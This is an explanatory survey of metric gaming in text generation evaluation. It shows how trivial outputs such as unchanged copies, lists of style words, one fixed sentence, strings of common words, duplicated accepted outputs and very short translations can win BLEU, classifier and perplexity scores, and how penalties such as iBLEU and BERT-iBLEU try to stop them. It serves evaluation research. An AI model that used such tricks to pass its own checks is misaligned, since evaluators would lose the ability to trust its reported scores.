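# Metric gaming in text generation: trivial outputs that score well, and how combined and weighted scores try to prevent it

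## What automatic scores for generated text measure

Systems that translate, summarise, paraphrase or chat produce far more text than people have time to rate, so researchers leave much of the rating to programs. An automatic score is a number computed from an output, usually together with its source text or a human-written example of a good answer. It measures one property of the output, such as how many words the output shares with the example. A system can often raise its score without getting better at its task.

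Text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style (formal, polite, non-toxic) while keeping its content, shows the problem clearly. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, collected about 110,000 sentence pairs by taking informal sentences from the question-answering site Yahoo Answers and paying people to write formal versions. In one pair, *Gotta see both sides of the story* became *You have to consider both sides of the story*. The informal sentence is the source, which a system has to rewrite. The formal one is a reference, a human-written example of a good output that an evaluator can compare with the system's output.

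Evaluators of style transfer check whether an output has changed style as intended, keeps the meaning of the source, and is well formed (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*). These properties are usually called style accuracy, content preservation and fluency. Early papers measured only style, according to Pang (2019) in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, and researchers added the other two when they saw that an output in the right style could have lost the source's content or read unnaturally. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, dropped fluency because large language models have become so fluent. They had people rate style, factual accuracy, how usable a rewrite was, and whether unwanted content had leaked into it from the sample of the target style.

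### Style accuracy

Style accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style. The evaluator first trains the classifier on sentences of known style. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, wrote this share as $N_{right}/N_{total}$.

The result depends heavily on the classifier. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 papers and found that 14 used a small one-layer neural network. On a dataset of Shakespeare and modern English, such a network labelled 83.5% of real test sentences correctly, compared with 90.4% for a classifier built on the much larger RoBERTa language model. Rao and Tetreault started with a formality classifier trained on other Yahoo Answers sentences. On their own data, its scores had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings (1 would mean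 the same ranking, 0 no relation). Retraining it on thousands of new ratings raised the correlation only to 0.56.

A yes-or-no label also omits how formal a sentence is. In Rao and Tetreault's training data, the mean formality score rose from −1.06 for the informal sentences to 0.12 for the formal versions, on a scale where 0 is neutral. A typical good rewrite therefore sits close to the boundary between the two labels. Briakou and colleagues recommend predicting the degree of formality instead, and found that such a model agrees well with human raters.

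### Content preservation

The older way to measure content is to count shared words, and the standard score for this is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. Papineni (2002) based BLEU on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to professional human translations. BLEU measures closeness by n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the comparison text. Standard BLEU computes this share for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product), and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the comparison text.

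The table below compares two outputs with the source *Gotta see both sides of the story*, ignoring punctuation. One is the formal rewrite. The other comes from a copy baseline, a system that returns its source unchanged.

| Length of run | Formal rewrite | Copy of the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 of 9 | 7 of 7 |
| 2 words | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| 3 words | 3 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 words | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
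| BLEU | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The good rewrite gets less than half the score of the copy.

Embedding similarity tries to get past the exact words. An embedding model turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vector of the source, $v_s$, and that of the output, $v_o$:

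$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v_s \cdot v_o}{\|v_s\|\,\|v_o\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. Fu and colleagues built sentence vectors from word vectors by taking the minimum, mean and maximum of each coordinate over all the words in the sentence. Replacing *see* with *consider* should lower the similarity only slightly, because the two words have similar vectors, whereas BLEU counts the new word as a mismatch.

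### Comparing with the source or with a reference

BLEU and embedding similarity can both compare the output with either the source or a human-written reference. Comparing with the source is cheap because it needs no human writing, but changing the style also changes the words, so the score tends to fall as the system does more of what it should. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) criticizes source-based BLEU for this. The people who rewrote Rao and Tetreault's sentences made about 29 single-character edits per sentence on average, so their rewrites cannot score as high as an unchanged copy of the source.

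As a remedy, Mir and colleagues masked the style words in both texts before comparing them, using a word list drawn from a trained style classifier. Pang objects that a classifier cannot separate style words from words that are merely common in one collection. In a collection of Dickens, for example, the name *Oliver* is strong evidence of Dickens, but a rewrite into modern prose should keep it.

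Reference-based scoring compares the output with the human rewrite, which is already in the target style. A sentence has many good rewrites, but a reference records only one. For example, the output *One should consider each side of the story* shares four of its eight words with the reference but no run of four words, so plain BLEU gives it zero. The unchanged informal source shares five of its seven words and two of its four-word runs with the same reference, and it scores 0.46 even after the penalty for being shorter. Extra references reduce this problem, and Rao and Tetreault collected four for each test sentence, but evaluators do not always use them when they exist. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found 30 that computed reference-based BLEU on the popular Yelp review dataset.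 Only 6 of those used the additional references that other researchers had published for it.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, measured how closely content scores follow human ratings. On the outputs of existing systems, source-based BLEU correlated moderately well with human ratings, averaging 0.57 over five datasets, and it did better than reference-based BLEU on both datasets where they could compare the two. They then built a test set of 500 samples to separate changes in style from changes in content. For each source, they made one output that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the source's wording but contained an error. In one headline, China's president has lunch with the Brazilian first lady instead of the Brazilian president. On this set, the correlation with human ratings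 fell to −0.17 for source-based BLEU and from 0.62 to 0.01 for embedding similarity.

These are deliberately hard cases, so −0.17 is weak evidence of how BLEU performs on ordinary outputs. But the respectable figures on ordinary outputs now seem partly due to luck. Pauli and colleagues suspect that in the older datasets the successful outputs happened to resemble their sources and the failures did not. A large language model that they prompted with the source, the output and the intended style reached 0.82 on the hard set. Unlike a similarity score, the model had information about which changes the task called for.

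### Fluency

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. Of the 45 papers in Ostheimer and colleagues' review that scored fluency automatically, 40 used it. It relies on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text $X$ of $t$ tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the definition as

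$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, the same as for a blind choice among ten options at each step. Lower values mean more predictable text.

The formula doesn't specify which language model to use, and the value changes with the model and how it splits text into tokens, so perplexities from two papers are rarely comparable. Ostheimer and colleagues counted 34 different setups for measuring fluency, and 19 of the 89 papers did not mention how the language model was trained.

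Krishna and colleagues, like Pang, warn that an unnatural sentence made of common words may be predictable enough to have a low perplexity. They replaced perplexity with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences with human judgements of whether each is grammatically acceptable. The classifier accepted 89.7% of the human-written references in a formality dataset but only 79.1% of those in the Shakespeare dataset, perhaps because much of that English is four centuries old. A grammatical sentence can also be meaningless, as in Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which Mir and colleagues cite.

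### Trivial outputs and metric gaming

All of these scores are proxies. They measure something that usually accompanies a good rewrite, so an output can score well and still fail the task. Mir and colleagues describe a few ways this happens. A rewrite can take on the right sentiment but change a place name, or keep the content but repeat *the* over and over. It can also copy the source so closely that it reads naturally but keeps the original style.

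A trivial output is one produced by a rule that ignores the task, such as returning the source unchanged or giving the same sentence every time. In an early example, Fu and colleagues noted that a system could reach 100% style accuracy by emitting only words of the target style. Trivial outputs are useful to an evaluator because nobody can mistake them for good work, so a high score for one reveals a flaw in the score.

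Metric gaming means raising a score without improving what the evaluator wants it to measure. It can happen unintentionally. If a team trains ten versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest BLEU against the source text, it will tend to keep the version that changes the text least, even though nobody wanted a system that copies. Pang notes that snapshots of a single system from different points in training also balance style accuracy, content and fluency differently, so using one score to decide when to stop training can have the same effect.

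These scores are still in common use. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) reports classifier accuracy, cosine similarity between embeddings and a fluency score derived from perplexity, as a 2019 paper might have done. Other researchers now use a large language model as a judge for part of the evaluation. In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), GPT-4o mini gives each text a score from 0 to 100 for fluency and grammar, and content preservation is the average of two models' scores.

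Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 text generation papers from 2020 to 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share using language models as judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation at 43%, but papers kept using BLEU and the related metric ROUGE. A language model's judgment is also a proxy, and only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked their model judges against human ratings. Where researchers did check, the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Jangra and de Wynter tested 32 metrics, including language-model judges, in ten languages and found none that did well across all the languages and all the properties they rated.

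Yang and colleagues also checked 50 papers by hand to see whether authors stated which property each metric was meant to measure. For BLEU, authors did so in 12% of cases. Without this information, a reader who sees a higher BLEU score cannot tell whether the system preserves content better or copies more.

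## Finding the trivial outputs that win each score in style transfer

The simplest way to tell the two apart is to feed the unchanged source sentences to the metric as if a system had written them. An evaluator can check any score in a similar way by looking at what goes into the formula, thinking of a rule that would produce a high value without attempting the task, and scoring that rule's outputs alongside those of the real systems.

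Each score's inputs suggest most of the rules. A system can do well on style accuracy and perplexity while ignoring its source, because both depend on the output alone. It can maximise similarity to the source by copying the source unchanged, because that score doesn't depend on the target style.

### Copying the source

A copy always has a perfect BLEU against its own source, and it tends to read well too. *Style Transformer* (2019) tested copying alongside systems that reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Many researchers treat sentiment as a style, although changing it also changes what a sentence means. The unchanged reviews had a lower perplexity than the output of one competing system (41 versus 117), presumably because people wrote the reviews. Masking the style words before the comparison, as Mir and colleagues propose, doesn't lower a copy's score, since identical sentences are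 still identical after masking.

Copies also score well when compared with human references. In a formality test by Krishna and colleagues, copies scored 80.1 out of 100 for similarity to the references, while two leading systems scored 49.1 and 47.7. The researchers' grammar classifier passed 88.4% of the copies and about half of the two systems' outputs.

The copies scored low on style accuracy, with 5.2% on the formality data and 9.6% on the Shakespeare data. These scores equal the error rates of the two style classifiers on real test sentences because, with only two styles, a copy counts as the target style only when the classifier mislabels the source sentence. If a copy baseline scores much higher than the classifier's error rate, something is wrong with the classifier or the data.

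Mir and colleagues score style by running a classifier on both the source and the output and measuring how far the predicted probabilities move between styles. The score is negative if they move away from the target style. A copy scores exactly zero, even where the classifier is wrong, because it has the same probabilities as its source.

### Why copies beat real systems on Yelp

The best-known example of copying the source to win a score comes from the Yelp reviews, and it works because of how people wrote the references. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, paid crowdworkers to edit 1,000 test sentences so that the sentiment flipped but the content stayed the same, which often takes changing only a word or two. Suppose the source is *other than that, it's great* and the reference is *other than that, it's horrible*. The copy matches 4 of 5 single words, 3 of 4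 two-word runs, 2 of 3 three-word runs and 1 of 2 four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/5, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of 0.67, while a correct paraphrase such as *Apart from that, it's terrible* gets zero.

Building on a comparison in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (Pang and Gimpel, 2018), Pang compared untransferred sentences with published systems on these references. The table below gives some of the results. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100, style accuracy is a fraction, and the classifiers differ somewhat between rows.

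| System | BLEU against human references | Style accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untransferred source | 31.4 | 0.024 |
| Autoencoder with extra training losses (Pang and Gimpel) | 22.5 | 0.843 |
| Language model with classifier | 22.3 | 0.900 |
| Template (Li and colleagues) | 18.0 | 0.867 |
| Style embedding (Fu and colleagues) | 15.4 | 0.095 |
| Delete and retrieve (Li and colleagues) | 12.6 | 0.909 |
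| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 4.9 | 0.818 |

The untransferred sentences beat the best system by almost nine BLEU points, although nearly all of them have the wrong sentiment. Pang suggests that either earlier work had not surpassed the baseline of copying the input, or BLEU alone is not a good measure of style transfer. Pang adds that BLEU may still be a good measure of content preservation.

The style accuracies support the second reading, because a system with a BLEU of 22.3 and a style accuracy of 0.900 is more useful than a copy. But the first reading is partly right too. In the example above, a system that wrote *awful* in place of *great* would match the same runs as the copy and also score 0.67, and one that chose *horrible* would score 1. So a system that made only the necessary edits should score about as high as the copy or higher. The real systems score lower, which means they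 also change other words. BLEU doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless paraphrase.

The copy scores only 31.4 because people paraphrase too. Li and colleagues found that the crowdworkers kept 61% of the words that an automatic procedure had marked as content. In a sample of the content words they changed, 70% were unimportant, such as *whole* in *whole experience*.

The advantage of copying the input shrinks as the task requires more changes. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017), which introduced the cross-aligned autoencoder in the table, includes an experiment in which systems had to recover reviews after a cipher replaced words with code tokens. Returning the ciphered text unchanged gave a BLEU of 56.4 when the cipher replaced 20% of the vocabulary, 21.4 at 40%, and 0 at 100%. A BLEU of 20 could therefore be worse than copying on one dataset and much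 better on another, so readers need the copy baseline to interpret the score.

Some real systems come close to copying. According to Li and colleagues, the style embedding system in the table usually paraphrased its input. Sometimes it returned the input unchanged, as it did when given the product review *this is the worst game i have come across in a long time* to make positive. In Li and colleagues' own Yelp evaluation, this system and the template system both had a BLEU of 11.8, but style accuracy was 8.7% for the style embedding system and 81.7% for the template system.

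Researchers have nevertheless used BLEU against references to measure overall quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* lists the automatic scores in 23 papers on formality, and nine of those papers used BLEU this way. Four of the nine had no other automatic score, so their readers have no automatic way to check whether a system just copied its input.

### Emitting only words of the target style

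The trick that Fu and colleagues noted, emitting only words of the target style, is easiest to understand with logistic regression, the simple kind of classifier that Mir and colleagues used to build their list of style words. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the sentence, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)}}$$

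Here $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th word and $b$ is a constant. Ordinary words have weights near zero, so a sentence made only of heavily weighted words gets a probability near 1. Mir and colleagues' positive words include *mouthwatering*, *delightfully*, *wonderfully*, *marvelous* and *refreshing*. Those five words in a row would score higher than most real reviews. Neural classifiers don't simply add up weights, but they also score the output without using the source.

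An evaluator can also find such words by counting. Li and colleagues count how often a phrase occurs in each style, add 1 to both counts, and divide one by the other. On Yelp, they treat the phrase as a marker of a style if the result is above 15 with that style's count on top. A phrase that occurs 31 times in positive reviews and once in negative ones qualifies as a positive marker, since (31 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 16.

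A list of such words scores low on content preservation because it has almost nothing in common with the source. It should also score low on fluency, since few people write five adjectives and adverbs in a row and a language model would assign each one a low probability. Attaching the same words to a copy of the source is harder to catch. Real outputs include milder versions of the word list. One system that Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) built in *Style Transfer for Texts* turned *no call, no nothing* into *deliciously call, deliciously community*.

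Content words can also raise a style score. On Amazon product reviews, Li and colleagues found no correlation between classifier scores and human ratings of sentiment across systems (−0.04, compared with 0.99 on Yelp). Reading the outputs, they noticed that some kinds of product get mostly good or mostly bad reviews, so the classifier had learned to treat the product as evidence of the sentiment. A handful of systems is too few for a precise correlation, but the explanation suggests that a system could raise its style accuracy by writing about a product that gets better reviews.

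### Returning one fixed sentence

A system can avoid the fluency problem by always outputting one well-written sentence in the target style. Krishna and colleagues give the example of a Shakespeare system that answers every input with *Wherefore art thou Romeo?* If the classifier labels that line as Shakespeare, style accuracy is 100%, and fluency is high because the line is well written. Only the content preservation score is low, because the output is unrelated to the input.

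Human evaluation doesn't guard against trivial outputs if the raters don't see the source. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* points this out about its own evaluation. In one part, judges rated only the fluency and sentiment of the outputs, so a system that always gave the same fluent sentence with the target sentiment would have done very well. That system would fail in the other part, where judges saw the source next to the outputs of two systems and chose the output that kept the meaning but reversed the sentiment.

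The two parts gave different results for real systems. The paper compared its autoencoder with the model from *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017), which often changed the sentiment by writing an entirely new sentence. That model scored higher on automatic style accuracy (83.5% against 78.4%), on the judges' sentiment labels (70.8% against 62.6%) and on fluency (3.2 against 2.8 out of 4). When the judges could see the source, it no longer led, scoring 41.0% against 41.5% for overall transfer.

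Pang names these two papers as early examples of work that used style accuracy as the only automatic score. This was more reasonable than it sounds for *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, because its main test measured 30,000 sentences that the model generated from a sentiment label, with no source text whose content could be lost. When researchers used the same score for rewriting, there was a source text, and the score didn't measure whether the output kept its content.

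Pang and Gimpel tracked one model as it learned to make negative reviews positive. After half a pass through the training data, its style accuracy was 0.87 and its similarity to the source was 0.65. At that point, it rewrote a complaint about a host who left without a word as *the food is the best and the food is the*. After seven and a half passes, similarity had risen to 0.81, but style accuracy had fallen to 0.58. Selecting the version with the highest style accuracy would therefore have meant keeping the one trained for only half a pass.

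Retrieval systems are a less trivial version of the fixed sentence. One of Li and colleagues' baselines searches a collection of target-style sentences for the one closest in content to the source and returns it word for word. On Yelp, it had the highest style accuracy of their seven systems, 95.4%, and the lowest BLEU, 0.4. For a complaint about slow and lazy service, it returned a sentence about a massive veggie hoagie and good customer service. Human raters still judged 25% of its outputs successful on all criteria, compared with 21% for the template system, which had a BLEU of 11.8. So a BLEU near zero is a reason to read the outputs, but it doesn't prove that they are trivial.

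### Stringing common words together

Common words lower perplexity because they are easy to predict. Suppose a language model gives *food* a probability of 1/20 at some point in a ten-token sentence, and *tuna* a probability of 1/2,000. Writing *food* instead of *tuna* makes that token 100 times as probable. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten probabilities, so it falls by a factor of $100^{1/10} \approx 1.58$, or about 37%, if the other probabilities stay the same. The sentence is no more natural than before, and the reader no longer learns that the dish was tuna. A system that does this whenever it can ends up producing strings of common words.

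Pang and Gimpel found that outputs with abnormally low perplexity are typically meaningless, so they penalise perplexities that are too low as well as too high. With the settings they learned from human preferences, the fluency part of their score is

$$\min(97 - \text{PPL},\; \text{PPL} + 37)$$

with negative values counted as zero. It reaches its maximum of 67 at a perplexity of 30, which is close to the 27.4 that their language model gave to real Yelp sentences. The penalty on the low side is mild, though. A text with the lowest possible perplexity, 1, still gets 38, the same as a text with a perplexity of 59.

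Perplexity measures fluency fairly well on ordinary outputs. In Pang and Gimpel's tests on 150 sentences per dataset, the ranking by perplexity had a correlation of 0.81 with human fluency ratings on Yelp and 0.67 on literature. The weakness matters most when a system or developer tries to minimize perplexity.

Strings of common words score low on content preservation because they omit whatever was specific to the source. A classifier for grammatical acceptability can also reject such a string if it is ungrammatical. Style accuracy is less reliable for detecting these strings. For example, *the food is the best and the food is the* contains only common words, but *best* is a strong sign of a positive review.

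### Swapping rejected outputs for accepted ones

Each of the tricks so far fails badly on at least one score. Tikhonov and colleagues describe a manipulation that raises style accuracy to 100% without an obvious loss elsewhere. It needs a style classifier inside the system and works on a batch of outputs:

1. Run the classifier on every output and pick out those with the wrong style.
2. For each of these, search the accepted outputs in the same batch for the one with the highest BLEU against the rejected output's source.
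3. Return a duplicate of that sentence instead.

Suppose the system fails to make *the beer was warm and flat* positive. If it has rewritten another customer's review in the batch as *the beer was nice and cold*, it can return that sentence for both reviews. The sentence has the right sentiment, shares several words with the source and reads well, but it is a rewrite of the other customer's review.

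The researchers divided the rejected outputs into ten equal groups and replaced one group after another. Style accuracy rose to 100%, while BLEU against the source stayed within the margin of error. BLEU against the human references also rose, probably in part because the duplicates, like the references, contain words of the target style. All four architectures they tested behaved similarly.

Two details weaken the result somewhat. Retraining the same model from scratch could change BLEU by up to 8 points, so a modest loss of content could go undetected. The 100% figure also depends on the system's own classifier agreeing with the evaluator's, and some of the duplicates would probably fail if the evaluation used a different classifier.

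The argument still shows that good scores for both style and content don't guarantee that any particular sentence is a good rewrite. Krishna and colleagues make a similar point with a system that mixes copied inputs with random sentences in the target style. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) cites the manipulation as a reason to be cautious with BLEU.

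Tikhonov and colleagues recommend that researchers also report BLEU against human rewrites. This is an odd remedy, because their own manipulation raises that score, as they acknowledge, and Pang's untransferred sentences score highest on it. Counting repeated outputs would detect the manipulation more directly, since it works by duplicating sentences. A person who reads each output next to its source would also notice the problem.

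The table below lists each strategy with the scores it wins and the scores that expose it.

| Strategy | Score won | Score that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the source | Content preservation, fluency | Style accuracy |
| Emit only target-style words | Style accuracy | Content preservation, fluency |
| Return one fixed sentence in the target style | Style accuracy, fluency | Content preservation |
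| String common words together | Fluency measured by perplexity | Content preservation, often a grammar classifier |
| Swap rejected outputs for accepted ones | Style accuracy, BLEU against references | None of the usual three reliably; a count of repeated outputs |

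## Copying, shortening and padding in other tasks that start from an input

Translation, paraphrasing, simplification and summarisation also start from an input text, and trivial outputs much like those in style transfer can score well in these tasks. Researchers often responded by changing the metric's formula so that the trivial output would score poorly, instead of relying on a second score to expose it. Most of these changes work against the output they were designed to stop, but a different trivial output can still score well.

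### Very short translations

Copying the source does little to raise a translation's score because the source is in the wrong language. A system can easily raise its n-gram precision by writing very little and leaving out any word that might not match, because precision is the share of the output's n-grams that appear in the reference translation.

*BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) gives the example of a Chinese sentence with three English references of 16 to 18 words. The output *of the* has perfect precision because both words and the pair occur in a reference. BLEU counts a word at most as often as it occurs in a single reference, so *the* written seven times scores 2/7 when the reference contains it twice. That limit doesn't affect *of the*, which repeats nothing.

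The usual remedy would be recall, the share of the reference's words that the output contains. Papineni and colleagues rejected it because BLEU compares an output with several references at once. If the references are *I always do*, *I invariably do* and *I perpetually do*, then *I always invariably perpetually do* recalls the most words and is the worst translation. They multiplied the precision score by a brevity penalty instead:

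$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the number of words in the output and $r$ is the number in the reference closest in length. For the output *of the*, $c$ is 2 and $r$ is 16, so the penalty is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009. A 12-word output would keep $e^{-1/3}$, or about 72%, of its score. Papineni wrote that the penalty "acts like a cheating detector". Outputs that are too long need no separate penalty because their extra words lower precision.

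Under the closest-length rule, shortening an output can remove its length penalty. Suppose the references have 10 and 16 words. A 14-word output is closer in length to the longer reference, so the penalty reduces its score by 13%. If the system deletes two words, the output is closer to the shorter reference and the penalty disappears. A common variant always uses the shortest reference, which prevents this but lets shorter outputs avoid the penalty.

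A larger gap arises because BLEU computes its length penalty over the whole test set. One missing word is a large share of a short sentence, so penalizing each sentence separately would be harsh. Papineni and colleagues therefore added up the lengths of all the outputs and computed a single penalty. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues point out in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* that this lets a long translation make up for a short one elsewhere. If two references have 10 words each and the outputs have 15 and 5, the totals match and there is no penalty.

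Chiang and colleagues let their translation system delete whole sentences to test how much it could leave out. It deleted 8–10% of its input without a significant loss of BLEU. The system translated each sentence separately, so the deleted content couldn't have appeared elsewhere in the translation.

The same gap can affect ordinary comparisons between systems. Chiang and colleagues trained one Arabic–English system on news, one on blogs and one on both. Each specialised system had a higher BLEU than the mixed system on its own kind of text, but on the combined test set the mixed system beat the specialists' combined output by one BLEU point. The mixed system wrote about 1.35 English words per Arabic word, which was long for news and too short for blogs, and the extra words in the news made up for the missing words in the blogs.

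Their repair counts each output's length only up to the length of its reference:

$$c_{\text{strict}} = \sum_i \min(|c_i|, |r_i|)$$

In the example with outputs of 15 and 5 words, $c_{\text{strict}}$ is 10 + 5 = 15 against a total reference length of 20, so the penalty is again 0.72. The strict version heavily penalised the system that deleted sentences, and deletion almost stopped when the researchers retrained the system to maximise the new score. The average correlation with human judgements also rose, from 0.67 to 0.72. But the strict penalty still measures only length, so if a system drops a difficult phrase and fills the space with other words, only the precision part of BLEU can lower its score.

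### Paraphrases that repeat the input

In paraphrasing, the source and the output are in the same language, so copying the input can again score competitively. Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, compared unchanged inputs with the best published results on three datasets. The table below shows BLEU and METEOR, another overlap score from translation, which can also credit synonyms and different forms of the same word.

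| Dataset | BLEU, copy | BLEU, best system | METEOR, copy | METEOR, best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 65.3 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 20.2 |
| Quora questions | 41.6 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 33.6 |
| MSCOCO image captions | 19.0 | 44.0 | 23.9 | 34.7 |

On the Twitter dataset, Mao and Lee could cut off the first 42% of the input and still beat the best system's BLEU score. Earlier papers hadn't listed their test sentences, so Mao and Lee scored copies on the full Twitter and Quora datasets. Random samples of the same size as the earlier test sets gave similar scores on Quora and higher scores on Twitter, so the choice of sentences probably doesn't explain why copies scored well.

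The differences between datasets come from how people made them. The Twitter pairs are tweets that link to the same web page, and many of them share most of their wording. The MSCOCO pairs are captions that different people wrote for the same picture, and one person may mention a dog that another leaves out. Raters gave these captions 3.38 out of 5 for relevance to each other, compared with 4.82 for the Quora pairs. So copying loses most clearly on MSCOCO, whose references are the least faithful paraphrases.

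#### Subtracting the overlap with the source

A repair had existed for seven years. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed iBLEU, which rewards overlap with the references and subtracts overlap with the source:

$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{references}) - (1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{source})$$

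The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the score penalises copying. Sun and Zhou produced paraphrases by translating English into Chinese and back, and tuned the system to maximise iBLEU at several values of $\alpha$.

| α | BLEU against references | BLEU against source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain BLEU) | 30.8 | 53.5 |
| 0.9 | 28.3 | 48.1 |
| 0.8 | 27.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.7 | 23.3 | 26.3 |

Two annotators then rated 100 outputs at each setting. At $\alpha = 1$, they judged the output almost the same as its source in 62 of 200 ratings, and the meaning the same in 114. At $\alpha = 0.7$, those counts fell to 9 and 60. Below 0.6, the outputs became incomprehensible. Sun and Zhou suggest choosing $\alpha$ to suit the application, with a lower value for tasks such as rewording search queries, where variety matters more.

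Whether iBLEU defeats a copy depends on $\alpha$ and on the data. In a test on Quora questions by Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, copies had a BLEU of 30.4 against the references. Since a copy's BLEU against its source is 100, its iBLEU is

- $0.9 \times 30.4 - 0.1 \times 100 = 17.4$ at $\alpha = 0.9$
- $0.7 \times 30.4 - 0.3 \times 100 = -8.7$ at $\alpha = 0.7$

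The published table gives the copy an iBLEU of 24.3, which doesn't fit the formula. All seven rows of the table match $0.9 \times \text{BLEU} - 3.04$, and 3.04 is a tenth of the copy's BLEU, 30.4. It looks as if the researchers subtracted the overlap between the source and the reference, which is the same for every system, instead of the overlap between the source and the output. With this corrected, iBLEU at $\alpha = 0.9$ still scores the copy above the model that human raters preferred. That model had a BLEU of 14.1, so even if it had shared no words with its sources, its iBLEU would have been only 12.7, compared with 17.4 for the copy.

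Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.7 makes the copy lose, with a score of −8.7. But an unrelated sentence that shares no words with the source or the references then scores higher than the copy, at 0.

#### Replacing word overlap with similar meaning

Niu and colleagues proposed a successor, BERT-iBLEU, that needs no references. It measures meaning with BERTScore, which represents each word by a vector that depends on the surrounding words and matches it to the most similar word in the other text. If $B$ is the BERTScore between source and output, and $S$ is the BLEU between them, then

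$$\text{BERT-iBLEU} = \frac{\beta + 1}{\dfrac{\beta}{B} + \dfrac{1}{1 - S}}$$

with $\beta = 4$, so that meaning counts more than new wording. For a paraphrase with $B = 0.95$ and $S = 0.3$, the result is $5/(4.21 + 1.43) = 0.89$. For a copy, $S$ is 1, the second fraction becomes infinite and the score is 0. A paraphrase that changes one word in a long sentence might have $B = 0.98$ and $S = 0.8$, and would get 0.55.

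On the Quora questions, copies beat every model on BLEU and ROUGE but scored 0 out of 100 on BERT-iBLEU, while the researchers' best model scored 83.1. When both human annotators agreed on which of two outputs was better, BERT-iBLEU gave that output the higher score 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU and 39.4% for iBLEU. These percentages probably make the new metric look slightly better than it is, because every comparison involved the researchers' own model, and they had used BERT-iBLEU to select outputs while developing that model. The apparent mistake in the calculation may also have lowered the iBLEU percentage.

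BERT-iBLEU is less effective against unrelated outputs because BERTScore rarely comes close to zero. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) tested BERTScore on 20 pairs of short phrases with different meanings, such as *encrypted storage for document security* and *compression for storage reduction*, and reports a score of about 60 out of 100 with the best of three language models. An output with $B = 0.6$ and no overlap with its source would get a BERT-iBLEU of $5/(6.67 + 1) = 0.65$, or 65 out of 100, which is higher than the 61.5 that Niu and colleagues measured for one of their comparison systems. This calculation is only a rough guide because the two papers computed BERTScore differently and some of the 20 pairs share a topic. An evaluator can find the real value by pairing each source with another source's output and scoring the result.

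BERT-iBLEU is still in use. *SMCLM* (2025) reports it for paraphrase generation, along with a version that replaces BERTScore with the similarity of whole-sentence embeddings. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (2025) instead reports overlap with the source separately, using the Jaccard score, which is the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. A copy has a Jaccard score of 1, so a reader who checks this score can recognise a copy without a combined formula.

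### Simplifications that copy or chop the input

Copying the input scores extremely well on BLEU in text simplification, the task of rewriting a sentence so that it is easier to read. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, asked four people to split long sentences into shorter ones without changing their meaning. Against eight references per sentence, the human splits got an average BLEU of 73.0 and the unchanged input got 94.6. Human raters saw a much smaller difference, giving the splits 4.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning and 4.43 for grammar, compared with 5.00 and 4.80 for the input.

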